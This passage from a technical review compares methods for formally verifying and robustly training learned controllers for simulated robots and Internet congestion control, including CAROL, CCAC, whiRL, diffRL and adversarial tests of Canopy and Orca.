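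A controller that ignores its observations has a gap of zero, so the penalty alone wouldn't rule out useless controllers. The guaranteed reward is better for comparing finished controllers, because a useless one scores badly on it.

Despite the method's aim, Yang and colleagues trained with a one-step horizon in all their experiments. They calculated bounds over longer horizons only when evaluating the finished controllers. The results therefore don't show whether training on many steps at once works, or whether it would improve the guarantees.

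### What model error does to the guarantee

The guarantee is only as good as the learned model. Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − (1/√δ) × √(Var/N) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) × C

R is the true expected reward under the worst allowed adversary. R̂ is the verifier's lower bound, averaged over N sampled runs of T steps, and Var is the variance of that bound between runs. The middle term accounts for sampling and subtracts about 0.9 standard deviations with 25 runs and 95% confidence.

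The last term accounts for steps at which the model is wrong by more than the margin in step 3. If δ_E is the chance of this at one step, then 1 − (1 − δ_E)^T bounds the chance that it happens at least once in a run. The reward in such a run can fall below the bound by at most the constant C.

| Steps | δ_E = 1% | δ_E = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
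| 100 | 0.63 | over 0.99 |

With a 1% chance of error per step, the factor over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. Yang and colleagues used margins that covered 90% of model errors, which corresponds to the 10% column. Their reported certified rewards are values of R̂, before either deduction.

C also grows with the length of the run, at a rate that depends on how much the controller and model together can amplify a difference between two states. After 100 steps, C is 900 times a fixed quantity if they shrink the difference by 10% per step, and about 1.4 million times that quantity if they enlarge it by 10% per step. A wider margin makes δ_E smaller, but it also widens every range the verifier computes.

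The theorem assumes that the error rate δ_E holds for every state and action, but Yang and colleagues estimated it from a held-out fifth of their data. Learned models, like learned controllers, are unreliable in states not covered in training, so an adversary might push the robot into states where the model is much less accurate.

### CAROL's results on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which robots with different bodies learn to move forward. They compared it with MBPO, the learning algorithm it builds on, and with two other robust methods. SA-PPO limits how much an observation error can change each action, and RADIAL-PPO uses a bound on the loss at a single step. The table gives average rewards without and with an attack on the observations.

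| | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,686 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL helped most where MBPO was vulnerable to attack. On Ant, the attack reduced MBPO's reward by 90% and CAROL's by only 6%. CAROL's lead over SA-PPO on Ant is too small to be meaningful, since the rewards vary by more than 100 points between runs. On HalfCheetah, CAROL's reward without an attack was 24% below MBPO's. On Walker2d, SA-PPO did better than CAROL both with and without the attack.

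CAROL consistently had better guaranteed rewards than the other methods over short horizons. The final checks used CROWN, a verifier with tighter bounds than interval bound propagation, but CAROL's guarantees still became poor at 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah. A full run lasts 1,000 steps. The checks allowed observation errors of only 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than the errors used in training and in the attacks.

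Yang and colleagues then repeated the checks assuming the learned model had no error. The guarantees improved, and those for Walker2d were reasonable over longer horizons, so model error had partly limited the Walker2d results. The guarantees still generally declined as horizons lengthened, as one would expect if widening bounds were the main cause.

### Training towards longer horizons

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train controllers directly on long horizons. They define safety to mean that no run from any starting state in a given region reaches an unsafe state within K steps. They assume that a small neural network with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons describes the motion exactly, so the proofs don't have to account for random noise or model error.

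The method starts with a controller trained with ordinary safe reinforcement learning and divides the starting region into a grid of cells. It tries to prove every cell safe at each step in turn, up to step K. Cells that fail add a penalty to the training loss, based on how far their computed range of states overlaps the unsafe region. Training that makes step 30 safe can undo the proof for step 12, so the method stores cells that came close to the unsafe region at earlier steps and keeps training on them.

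Differentiating a bound through dozens of steps takes a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues therefore split the horizon into segments and use each variable's range at the end of one segment as the start of the next. Training then differentiates through only the last segment. For 20 steps of a lane-following task, this cut the time for 20 epochs from 186 to 25 seconds. Keeping only the ranges discards information about how the variables depend on each other, but training can compensate by favouring controllers whose ranges stay small.

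Some starting cells may still fail at the end. The method groups these by the kind of violation, such as hitting a particular obstacle, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group until every cell has a controller with a proof. At runtime, the starting state determines which copy to use.

| Task | Steps proved safe from every start | Best of five other methods | Average reward, compared with the best other method |
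|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 vs 383 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles in a car | 50 | 13 | 401 vs 393 |
| Drone in 2D, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 vs 411 |
| Drone in 2D, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 vs 374 |
| Drone in 3D, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 vs 145 |

By design, the proofs cover the entire starting region at these horizons. The best other method proved 99.8% of it safe in lane following, 83% for the car, 60% and 57% for the two 2D drone tasks, and 41% for the 3D drone. With a single controller, Wu and colleagues' method proved about 97% of the region safe on the 2D drone tasks and 75% in 3D, so the extra controllers mattered most on the hardest task.

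In lane following, the other methods already kept the car safe when it started from at least 99.9% of sampled states, and removing the remaining failures reduced the reward by 44%. The case for a proof is stronger for the 3D drone, where the safest of the other methods failed from nearly 12% of starting states.

Fifteen steps of the 3D drone task last only 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states for each task and found no violations in runs of 500 steps, which is reassuring but isn't a proof. They acknowledge that a finite-horizon guarantee is weaker than forward invariance, which means that a system starting inside a certain safe set never leaves it. A proof of forward invariance needs to consider only one step of the control loop, because the same argument applies to every later step. Such a set is hard to find for a neural network controller.

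### Faster and tighter bounds in 2026

A better verifier could keep track of how the correction depends on the deviation, which a box discards. For the stabilising controller at the start of this section, which halves the queue's deviation, it could represent the deviation as 10z, where z is between −1 and 1. The correction is then 5z, using the same z, and the new deviation is 10z − 5z = 5z, so the verifier gets the right range of −5 to 5.

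*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses this kind of representation throughout a run. Its tool, DiffReach, describes each set of states by a linear function of the original uncertainty plus a small interval for everything the function misses. It uses a version of CROWN to pass this description through neural networks, and a method from classical control theory to pass it through equations of motion. Every operation has a fixed size, so a graphics processor can analyse many sets at once, and the results can be differentiated during training.

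In a test on 128 starting sets over 10 steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than CROWN, with only slightly looser bounds. For a drone modelled in continuous time, an existing tool based on plain intervals took about as long as DiffReach but gave much looser bounds, which were infinite in up to 95% of cases. DiffReach also analysed 100 steps of a swarm of six connected drones (72 state variables) in 0.2 seconds.

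Shen and Chou use the tool in training by adding a penalty for the total width of the computed ranges. They gradually lengthen the horizon, as Wu and colleagues do, while reducing the initial uncertainty from a large value to the intended one. Models and controllers trained this way had much tighter bounds and only slightly worse ordinary performance. The penalty favours predictable motion but doesn't by itself require the motion to be safe.

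Long horizons remain difficult. For a drone controlled by a neural network, the median volume of the computed set was 1.9 times that of the states found by sampling. With a horizon five times longer, the ratio rose to 18.6, and splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced it to 6.2. These figures exclude runs with infinite bounds, which made up 42% of cases without splitting and 24% with it.

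Shen and Chou point out that the guarantees hold for the learned model of motion, and that the tool still works poorly on abrupt changes such as contact between objects. Congestion control also has abrupt changes, such as when Cubic cuts its congestion window after a packet loss.

### Why a network is harder to model than a robot

Canopy doesn't support temporal properties, which concern sequences of actions. Yang and colleagues explain that supporting them would require a model of the network, which generally needs strong assumptions. They suggest adding a hand-designed or learned model in future work.

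A learned model like CAROL's would fit a network poorly. A robot's current position, speed and action largely determine its next state, but a sender can't observe the link's capacity, the buffer size or the other traffic. CAROL also assumes that the size of random disturbances doesn't depend on the state, but in a network it often does. Arun gives the example of routers that send packets in groups whose size depends on the link rate and the queue length. The capacity of Canopy's 256 links never changes, so a model trained on them would be least reliable on the fluctuating links where Orca failed.

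### A path model for hand-written controllers

Arun's tool, CCAC, specifies what the network is allowed to do rather than predicting what it will do. It treats the whole network path as an adversary with four restrictions. We can illustrate these with the example link, which carries 4,000 packets per second and has a buffer of 160 packets. Suppose the path may also add up to 10 ms of jitter, which is delay unrelated to congestion.

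- Permits to send, called tokens, arrive at 4,000 per second, and every packet that leaves uses one.
- The path may hold packets back even when it has tokens, but no token may wait longer than 10 ms.
- The path may discard a new token only when it has more tokens than waiting packets, which means that the sender isn't using the full capacity.
- The path may drop packets only when the waiting packets outnumber the tokens by 160.

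After leaving this queue, each packet takes a further fixed 20 ms to complete the round trip. If the sender always has packets waiting, the path must deliver between 3,960 and 4,000 of them in the first second, but it may deliver anywhere from 40 to 120 in any 20 ms. A controller measuring throughput over 20 ms could therefore get 24 or 72 Mbps on a link that always carries 48 Mbps.

These rules cover rate limiters, Wi-Fi equipment that sends in bursts, scheduling delays in computers, and many combinations of them. Arun proves that two such paths in series, with unlimited buffers, behave like one path with the lower of the two rates and the sum of the two jitters. With limited buffers, the proof needs extra conditions.

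An early version of the model was too permissive because it limited the number of waiting tokens instead of their waiting time. The path could then hold a small window's packets forever, so every controller would have failed.

To use CCAC, an engineer writes the controller's rules as logical formulas and uses the solver to check whether any behavior the path model allows could lead to a bad outcome.

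In one query, the solver searched for a case where AIMD, the classic add-one, halve-on-loss rule, loses packets while its window is no larger than the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), with a buffer of 2 BDP and jitter of up to one round trip. It found one in which losses come in two bursts. AIMD halves its window only for the first burst, because both belong to the same round of data. When the sender learns of the second burst, it releases many packets at once, which overflows the buffer and makes AIMD halve its window again.

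Each query covers a limited time with a constant link rate. Engineers can extend the result by induction if they show that the controller always ends a period in as good a condition as it started. This is much like a proof of forward invariance. Arun used CCAC to modify BBR and proved that the new version always converges to full utilisation with bounded delay in this model. By 2023, Meta was using that version for most of its user-facing traffic.

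Proofs in this model can also show that a goal is impossible. Arun proves that if a controller settles into a narrow range of delays on an ideal link, and jitter can exceed twice the width of that range, then some path exists on which one flow starves another. Vegas, for instance, may try to keep four packets in the queue. Those packets take 0.5 ms to send at 96 Mbps and 0.05 ms at 960 Mbps, so a measurement error of 0.45 ms can change Vegas's sending rate tenfold. Rewarding a learned controller for both steady, low delay and fairness would be futile on such paths.

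These errors are much larger than those in Canopy's robustness property. With 2 ms of queueing delay, a 5% error is 0.1 ms, while Wi-Fi alone can add tens of milliseconds of jitter. So a controller could be certified robust at every step and still react badly to ordinary Wi-Fi.

### Obstacles to training with the path model

CCAC works on rules a few dozen lines long, and Arun notes that its success depends on how the engineer writes them. Orca's neural network has 512 hidden neurons, each behaving differently for positive and negative inputs. An exact solver might handle one decision, but ten decisions in a row involve 5,120 such neurons along with all the possible behaviors of the network path. Cubic's growth curve and Orca's exponential rescaling add nonlinear formulas, which are much harder for solvers than linear ones.

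Speed matters too, because training needs an answer at every step. If each query took a minute, 50,000 of them would take almost five weeks. The answers are also yes or no, a kind of reward that Canopy rejected as too sparse. A training program could get a graded score by testing whether utilisation can fall below 50%, then 75% or 25%, and so on, but locating the limit to within 1% would take about seven queries.

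Differentiable bounds, like those of DiffReach, would be faster. But a path that can deliver 40 or 120 packets in 20 ms adds new uncertainty at every step, on top of the uncertainty about its capacity. In CCAC's model this jitter doesn't accumulate, because total deliveries never fall more than 40 packets behind schedule while the link is busy. A verifier that bounded each step's deliveries separately would miss this limit and allow for a shortfall of 4,000 packets after 100 steps. To avoid this, it would need to track total deliveries and how they relate to the window, which is more than Canopy's boxes record.

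In a simpler setting, verification over whole runs has guided the search for a controller. Arun describes follow-up work in which a program generates short congestion control rules, and CCAC either proves that a rule performs well or returns a sequence of events that makes it perform badly. The search produces readable rules with proofs about throughput and delay, but so far only for a single flow at the bottleneck.

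## Formal analysis of controllers trained without a verifier

Most researchers who verify learned controllers do so only after training. The verifier then runs once, so it can take minutes or hours on a check that Canopy's verifier has to finish in milliseconds. This makes exact solvers practical. An exact solver that finishes either proves the property or returns an input that violates it, so a proof can't fail because of loose bounds.

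### Early checks of chosen situations

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) introduced whiRL in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. The tool checks several consecutive decisions by joining copies of the controller's network. Each copy receives the previous copy's measurement history, shifted by one step. The researchers used whiRL on Aurora, the congestion controller that relies entirely on a neural network.

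| Expected behaviour of Aurora | Result |
|---|---|
| Under excellent conditions, the sending rate eventually changes | No violation within 10 decisions |
| Under excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Violated: Aurora can keep cutting its rate down to the minimum |
| Under heavy loss with a shallow buffer, the rate falls at once | Violated: Aurora can leave its rate unchanged |
| Under heavy loss with a shallow buffer, the rate eventually falls | No violation within 8 decisions; no answer after 24 hours for 9 or 10 |

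The repeated cuts under excellent conditions resemble Orca's collapse on the hand-built trace, where Orca kept its window small while delay was low. More training of the same kind didn't help. Two properties held after the first of seven training episodes and at the end, and the other two never held. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward penalized some mistakes very heavily, so Aurora quickly learned to avoid those and not others. Because the solver couldn't handle Aurora's original activation function, they tested a retrained copy, which earned similar rewards.

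whiRL also found violations in other systems. Pensieve, which selects the quality of each few seconds of streamed video, could download an entire short video at the lowest quality over a fast connection. DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computing cluster, violated three of four properties. For instance, it could try to start a job when no processor time or memory was free.

Dethise, Canini and Narodytska examined Pensieve with a different kind of solver in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve rarely chose 1,200 kilobits per second (kbps), one of its six bitrates. Dethise and colleagues proved that 1,200 kbps is never its most likely choice when the last four throughput measurements are all exactly 1,200 kbps, whatever the other inputs are. They also showed that, in both situations they tested, Pensieve's decision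 could change if its throughput measurements were missing and arbitrary values took their place.

Most of these checks cover a narrow set of situations that an engineer picked in advance. Engineers won't check other situations if they don't suspect a problem there.

### Comparing two copies of a controller

Zangooei and colleagues built diffRL, a tool to check properties over broad ranges of every input. Because nobody knows the right decision for each input, diffRL compares two decisions by the same network, one for a set of measurements x and one for slightly different measurements x + s.

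Their version of Aurora has nine inputs, which are three measurements from each of the last three intervals: the latency relative to the lowest latency seen, the share of packets acknowledged, and whether latency is rising or falling. The network's output a changes the sending rate as follows, where α is a constant:

new rate = old rate × (1 + αa) if a ≥ 0, and old rate ÷ (1 − αa) if a < 0

Aurora is monotonic in acknowledgements if a higher share of acknowledged packets, with everything else unchanged, never leads it to choose a lower rate. In symbols, a(x + s) ≥ a(x) for every x in the range and every s that raises only the acknowledgement inputs. Zangooei and colleagues limit the increase to 0.01 and count a violation only if a is at least 0.25 for x and at most −0.25 for x + s, meaning that a clear increase in the rate turns into a clear decrease. This test is more lenient, since Aurora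 could pass it even if a higher share of acknowledged packets lowered a from 0.9 to 0.1.

The thresholds allow for randomness, because Aurora's actual adjustment is a random draw around the network's output with a standard deviation of 0.5. With outputs of 0.25 and −0.25, the chance of drawing an increase and then a decrease is 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48%. (Zangooei and colleagues give about 40%, but their formula yields 48%.)

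For Aurora, a solver can search directly for an x and an s that meet both conditions. Pensieve is harder because it computes a score for each of its six bitrates and picks the highest, an operation that solvers handle badly. diffRL therefore runs a separate search for each forbidden pair of choices. For example, one property requires that a slight rise in measured throughput not lower the bitrate by three or more levels. Six pairs break this rule, such as 1,850 kbps followed by 300 kbps. For that pair, the solver looks for an input where 1,850 has the highest score in one copy and 300 has the highest score in the other. The property fails exactly when at least one of the six searches succeeds.

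diffRL can send each question to three solvers:

- Marabou works through the cases in which each neuron is active or inactive.
- Gurobi, a general optimisation program, represents each neuron's state by a variable that is 0 or 1.
- Alpha-Beta-CROWN computes bounds on the output and keeps splitting the problem until the bounds settle the question.

Each solver has 600 seconds per question, after which the question counts as undecided.

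Lin, He and colleagues also pair copies of a network in *NN4SysBench*, a set of test problems for verifiers that includes congestion controllers and video controllers. They describe many of their properties as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". This is a sensible way to read most violations of monotonicity, since a violation is a reason to look more closely at a controller but may not harm anyone's connection.

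### Aurora's results

Zangooei and colleagues checked three properties of Aurora. The first was monotonicity in acknowledgements. The second was monotonicity in latency, which requires that slightly lower latency not turn a rate increase into a decrease. The third was robustness, which requires that changing any of the inputs by up to 0.01 not reverse the direction of the rate adjustment.

| Part of each input's range | Gurobi | Marabou | Alpha-Beta-CROWN |
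|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | All three proved | All three proved | All three proved |
| 100% | All three violated | Undecided | Undecided |

These results overlap because robustness covers every change that the other two properties cover. A network that is robust on some range therefore also satisfies the other two there, and any violation of either one also violates robustness. The table thus amounts to one proof, of robustness on 70% of each range, and two separate violations on the full ranges.

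The proof also covers only about 4% of the possible input combinations, because it includes 70% of the range of each of nine inputs (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The excluded values lie at the ends of the ranges. On a quiet link, latency is at its minimum and every packet arrives, so two of the three measurements are at the ends of their scales. If the full ranges extend that far, the proof leaves out some of the most ordinary conditions on the Internet.

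Like Canopy's verifier, a solver can find violations by combining measurements that no real path would produce together, such as latencies that rise from one interval to the next and a reading that shows latency falling. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that some of the violations they found may be of this kind and suggest adding constraints on the inputs to exclude them. A single violation also doesn't show how often Aurora would make the mistake in use.

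### Violations during ordinary training

Zangooei and colleagues also checked Pensieve at several points during training, using Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN because Marabou doesn't support the structure of its network. Early versions often violated the throughput property. Later in training, the solvers proved the controller safe on more of the six questions, even though the reward didn't include the property. This makes sense because a controller that lowers video quality when the connection improves usually loses reward. But a few violations remained in the final versions, and further training made the controller unsafe again on some questions where the solvers had proved it safe.

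Orca's verifier reward, by contrast, fell during ordinary training. That reward can fall merely because the bounds loosen, whereas the solvers searched for actual drops of at least three quality levels. The effect of ordinary training on compliance probably also depends on how closely the reward and the property agree.

Network size strongly affected how many questions the solvers could settle. Zangooei and colleagues trained one version of Pensieve with 103,174 parameters and another with 27,142. The two earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the solvers left about 45% fewer questions undecided for the smaller one. A designer who plans to verify a controller should therefore try a smaller network first. Undecided questions were most common when the input ranges were widest, especially for questions about Pensieve's robustness.

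However, a smaller neural network isn't always more reliable. CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, had versions with two and three hidden layers. With 15 allocation levels, the three-layer version had many more violations than the two-layer one, while with 30 levels both mostly complied. But in the two-layer version with 30 levels, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29 when the mobile network was nearly idle.

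No solver was always best. For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the answered questions were answered by only one of the two solvers. Only Gurobi answered every question about the smaller CMARS networks, but Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi in one of the larger CMARS networks.

### Why exact solvers can't simply replace fast bounds

Exact verification would remove the looseness that complicates Canopy's verifier reward, but it takes too long to run at every training step. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) report that methods based on bounds consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of checks grows.

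Canopy performs ten checks per epoch, or 500,000 over 50,000 epochs. These take less than two hours in total at the 11 to 13 milliseconds per check that Yang and colleagues measured. They would take nine and a half years if each check used diffRL's full 600 seconds.

That comparison makes exact solvers look too slow, because diffRL's checks are much harder, with two copies of the network and a range for every input, while Canopy varies only the delay readings. The checks by Dethise and colleagues for missing measurements are closer to Canopy's because they also fix most inputs. Most of them took 7 to 9 seconds on a network with about 110,000 parameters, though one produced no answer within an hour. At 8 seconds each, Canopy's checks would still take more than six weeks.

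Besides the problem of speed, a check that runs out of time gives the learner no score. If the designer counts it as a failure, this rewards the learner for becoming easier to verify, the same distortion that loose bounds cause. The number of undecided questions also varied considerably during Pensieve's training, so the reward could change for reasons unrelated to the controller's behaviour. As with CCAC, turning yes-or-no answers into a graded score would take several queries per check.

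Training with fast bounds and occasionally using an exact solver would be more practical. At 8 seconds per check, running Canopy's ten checks at 100 points during training would take a little over two hours. The designer could then tell whether a low verifier reward came from bad decisions or loose bounds, at least for the states checked.

### Retraining on counterexamples

*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes Ouroboros, an automated system for supervised learning, where each training input comes with a correct answer. Ouroboros trains a network and verifies it. If verification fails, it adds the violating inputs and their correct answers to the training data and trains again. The loop ends successfully only when the network passes, so a finished network has a proof, which Canopy's training doesn't guarantee.

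In one test, a network had to predict where a database stores the record for a given key. The property required the prediction to be within a set distance of the true position for every possible key, including keys not in the database. Retraining on counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same network with a loss term based on computed bounds, and it had not passed after 24 hours.

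This is evidence that bounds are not always the better training signal. But the network had only one input, the key, so a modest number of extra examples could cover its range well. A congestion controller with 30 inputs has a far larger input space, where examples are more likely to miss violations.

Reinforcement learning also lacks the correct answers that Ouroboros depends on. A solver may show that Aurora wrongly cuts its rate after some history of measurements, but not which rate would have been best. The training program can't easily try other rates, because it would have to bring a simulated network into a state that produces exactly that history.

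Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a way around the missing answers. For them, a counterexample is a starting state from which the controller later reaches an unsafe state. They train a second network, called a safety critic, to predict

V(s) = the smallest value of c(s_t) over the run that starts in s

Here c is a safety margin that is negative exactly when a state is unsafe, so a negative V means that the run becomes unsafe at some point. The repair then goes as follows:

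1. Search for counterexamples with a verifier or a testing tool.
2. Retrain the critic until it gives every known counterexample a negative value.
3. Retrain the controller for high reward, subject to the critic's value being at least zero for those starting states.
4. Run the controller from the same states. If any run is still unsafe, go back to step 2. Otherwise, search for new counterexamples.

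With the critic, the training program does not have to simulate a whole run for every small change to the controller or differentiate through every step of a run.

If the repair finishes, and the search uses a verifier that never misses a violation, the controller is safe from every starting state. But the repair may never finish. For instance, the critic may forget the original controller's mistakes as it learns to flag the repaired controller's, and the controller can then return to its original behaviour. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping old unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this.

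They describe the algorithm but do not test it. The algorithm also assumes that a state and an action completely determine the next state, which is a poor description of an Internet path shared with other traffic.

### Choosing among independently trained networks

Another option is to train many controllers and use verification to choose among them. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, start from the idea that good controllers tend to make similar decisions in unfamiliar situations, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. For each pair of networks, they measure the largest disagreement on any input x in a chosen range:

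disagreement = maximum over x of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|

They find this maximum by binary search, using a solver to check at each step whether the difference can exceed a given value. They then average each network's disagreement with all the others, remove the quarter with the highest averages, and repeat until the remaining averages are similar.

Amir and colleagues started with 16 Aurora controllers that all performed well in training, where the initial sending rate was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the link's capacity. They then tested them on links with small buffers and initial rates up to eight times capacity, where only seven performed well. The selection procedure kept three of those seven and removed all nine poor controllers. Picking three controllers at random would avoid all nine only about 6% of the time. The procedure also removed every poor controller in two standard test problems, balancing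 a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley.

An advantage of this method is that the designer only has to specify the range of inputs, not write a property. But agreement doesn't prove that any decision is right. Controllers trained with the same reward can share a mistake, and the Aurora network that Eliyahu and colleagues checked failed the same two properties throughout its training. If all 16 networks had made such a mistake in the same way, the procedure would not have removed any of them for it.

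It also takes a lot of computation. The Aurora experiment needed 24,000 solver queries, and all but 12 finished within the limit of 12 hours per query. That may be acceptable once, before deployment, but it would be far too slow to repeat during training.

### Compliance as a cost during training

Zangooei and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a method closer to Canopy, in which the learner has to keep violations below a limit. The training program would have to measure compliance repeatedly as the network changed, so slow solvers would again be a problem. It could use fast bounds or random samples instead, but the bounds would be loose and the samples incomplete.

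They also point out that a designer can build monotonicity into the network's structure. If every weight on every path from an input to the output is zero or positive, and the activation functions never decrease, raising that input can't lower the output. For Aurora, this would guarantee without a solver that more acknowledgements never lower the rate. It wouldn't guarantee robustness, because a monotonic network can still react far too strongly to a small change.

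## Tests under adversarial network conditions and the repairs compared

A solver can find an input for which a controller produces a bad action, but it can't measure how much throughput the connection loses as a result. Chen and colleagues measured these losses with CCLab, which trains an adversary to disrupt a congestion controller while it runs. They tested both Canopy and Orca, so their results provide an outside check on Yang and colleagues' results.

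### How the adversary works

The adversary is a reinforcement learning agent that disrupts the controller in one of two ways. In some tests, it falsifies the minimum round-trip time that the controller receives, by up to 5% or up to 50%. In the others, it changes only the link's bandwidth, within a range of 1 to 96 Mbps.

Chen and colleagues first rewarded the adversary for lowering the reward that Orca trains on. The results were hard to compare, because the adversary mostly raised delay for Canopy and Orca but lowered both utilisation and delay for BBR and Vegas. A controller that sends less normally gets shorter queues in return, so lower utilisation alone doesn't prove that the adversary did any harm. They therefore switched to

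adversary's reward = −utilisation − penalty

where the penalty applies whenever queueing delay is below the controller's normal average. The adversary now has to waste capacity while keeping the queue at least as long as usual. It can do this by alternating. A sudden fall in bandwidth builds a queue, and a sudden rise then leaves the controller's window too small for the link.

With no limit on changes in bandwidth, the adversary jumped between 1 and 96 Mbps from one step to the next, which would defeat any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change per step to 48 Mbps. This limit is still loose, since two bandwidths drawn at random from the same range differ by only 32 Mbps on average.

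### Wrong values for the minimum round-trip time

The table gives utilisation and average queueing delay on 14 of the synthetic traces from the Canopy experiments, with 2 BDP buffers.

| | Undisturbed | Errors up to 5% | Errors up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3%, 19.2 ms | 94.2%, 20.3 ms | 91.7%, 22.2 ms |
| Orca | 81.4%, 4.3 ms | 80.5%, 4.5 ms | 73.7%, 4.2 ms |
| BBR | 81.5%, 6.0 ms | 76.9%, 6.7 ms | 66.8%, 6.3 ms |
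| Vegas | 70.9%, 2.9 ms | 70.8%, 3.0 ms | 60.3%, 2.7 ms |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, measurement errors of up to 50% reduced utilisation by 2.6 percentage points for Canopy and 7.7 for Orca, which supports the claim that Canopy tolerates bad measurements better. The 5% errors barely affected Orca, although Yang and colleagues had found drops of up to 18% with random errors of that size. The two results are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues added the errors to queueing delay and 18% was their worst case, while Chen and colleagues report averages.

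Canopy's longer queue may explain part of its advantage. On the example link (48 Mbps, 20 ms), 19.2 ms of queueing delay means about 77 waiting packets, so Canopy could cut its window by almost half before the link ran short of data. Orca's 4.3 ms means about 17 packets, which would absorb a cut of only 18%. On the recorded mobile traces, the controllers with the longest normal queues lost the least: Canopy lost 1 point, Orca 4, BBR 7 and Vegas 11. BBR breaks this pattern on the synthetic traces, probably because its estimate of how much data to keep in flight scales directly with the minimum round-trip time.

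### Adversarial bandwidth

For the bandwidth tests, Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each of six controllers and kept the most damaging trace from each adversary. They then ran every controller on all six traces. The controllers were Canopy, Orca, Cubic, Vegas, TCP Illinois and TCP LP. TCP Illinois reacts to both loss and delay, and TCP LP carries background traffic and slows down when delay grows.

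| Bandwidth trace | Canopy | Orca | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of ten) | 89.7%, 17 ms | 95.6%, 13 ms | 94.5%, 12 ms |
| Aimed at Canopy | 82.7%, 18 ms | 90.1%, 16 ms | 76.7%, 13 ms |
| Aimed at Orca | 87.7%, 69 ms | 85.5%, 62 ms | 95.4%, 51 ms |
| Aimed at Cubic | 88.5%, 79 ms | 85.5%, 72 ms | 86.8%, 44 ms |
| Aimed at Vegas | 84.8%, 20 ms | 90.9%, 18 ms | 75.7%, 15 ms |
| Aimed at Illinois | 85.4%, 25 ms | 83.5%, 22 ms | 81.0%, 20 ms |
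| Aimed at LP | 85.3%, 20 ms | 93.4%, 17 ms | 87.1%, 14 ms |

Chen and colleagues judge each controller by how much its performance drops from the random traces to its worst adversarial trace. Canopy dropped by 7 points and Orca by 12, compared with 17 to 30 for the four hand-written controllers. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust.

The drop is a questionable measure, though. Canopy fell from 89.7% to 82.7% and Orca from 95.6% to 83.5%, so their lowest levels were almost the same. Users are affected by the level they get, not by how far it fell. A controller that used only 20% of every link would have no drop. The drop is also measured from an average over ten random traces to the worst of six selected ones, so some drop would appear even if the adversaries had learned nothing.

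The level has a different weakness, because it penalizes a controller for conditions that no controller could handle. Comparing controllers on the same trace helps with this. On the trace aimed at Canopy, Orca used 90.1% of the link with less delay, so at least 7 points of Canopy's loss were avoidable. On the trace aimed at Orca, plain Cubic used 95.4%, also with less delay. Orca starts from Cubic's window, so its neural network's corrections lowered its link use by about ten points there.

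One can also compare how far each controller's utilisation fell below the highest that any of the six reached on the same trace. Canopy's largest shortfall was 8 points and Orca's was 10, but Canopy's average shortfall was 5 points and Orca's was 3. Canopy also had more delay than Orca on all six traces. These results suggest that Canopy's worst case is slightly milder but Orca usually does better, though six traces are too few to be confident about either conclusion.

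The true worst cases are probably more severe. For four of the six controllers, including Orca, the trace that lowered utilisation most was aimed at a different controller, so the adversaries targeting those four had not found the worst available conditions.

Chen and colleagues attribute the learned controllers' smaller drops to fast reactions. On the trace aimed at Canopy, the average slope of the congestion window was 7,149 for Canopy, 6,545 for Orca and 180 for Cubic. Large adjustments can't fully explain the smaller drops, because Canopy made the largest adjustments and still used less of the link than Orca.

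### Why Canopy's delay was higher than Orca's

In the undisturbed runs, Canopy's average delay was more than four times Orca's. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite for their performance-trained controller.

The buffer size is an unlikely cause of the reversal. Chen and colleagues used buffers of 2 BDP, and Canopy had lower delay than Orca in the earlier tests at both 1 and 5 BDP. It would be odd for the order to reverse only between those sizes, although Orca trained with 2 BDP buffers and may perform best at that size. The traces are also an unlikely cause, since both groups used the same synthetic set.

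A more likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues tested the robustness-trained controller. They don't say which of the two Canopy controllers they used, but the one they tested reached 94.3% utilisation, close to the 95% that Yang and colleagues measured for the robustness-trained one, also with 2 BDP buffers. A controller that has learned to react little to errors in delay may well let queues grow, and it should cope well with a wrong minimum round-trip time, as Canopy did.

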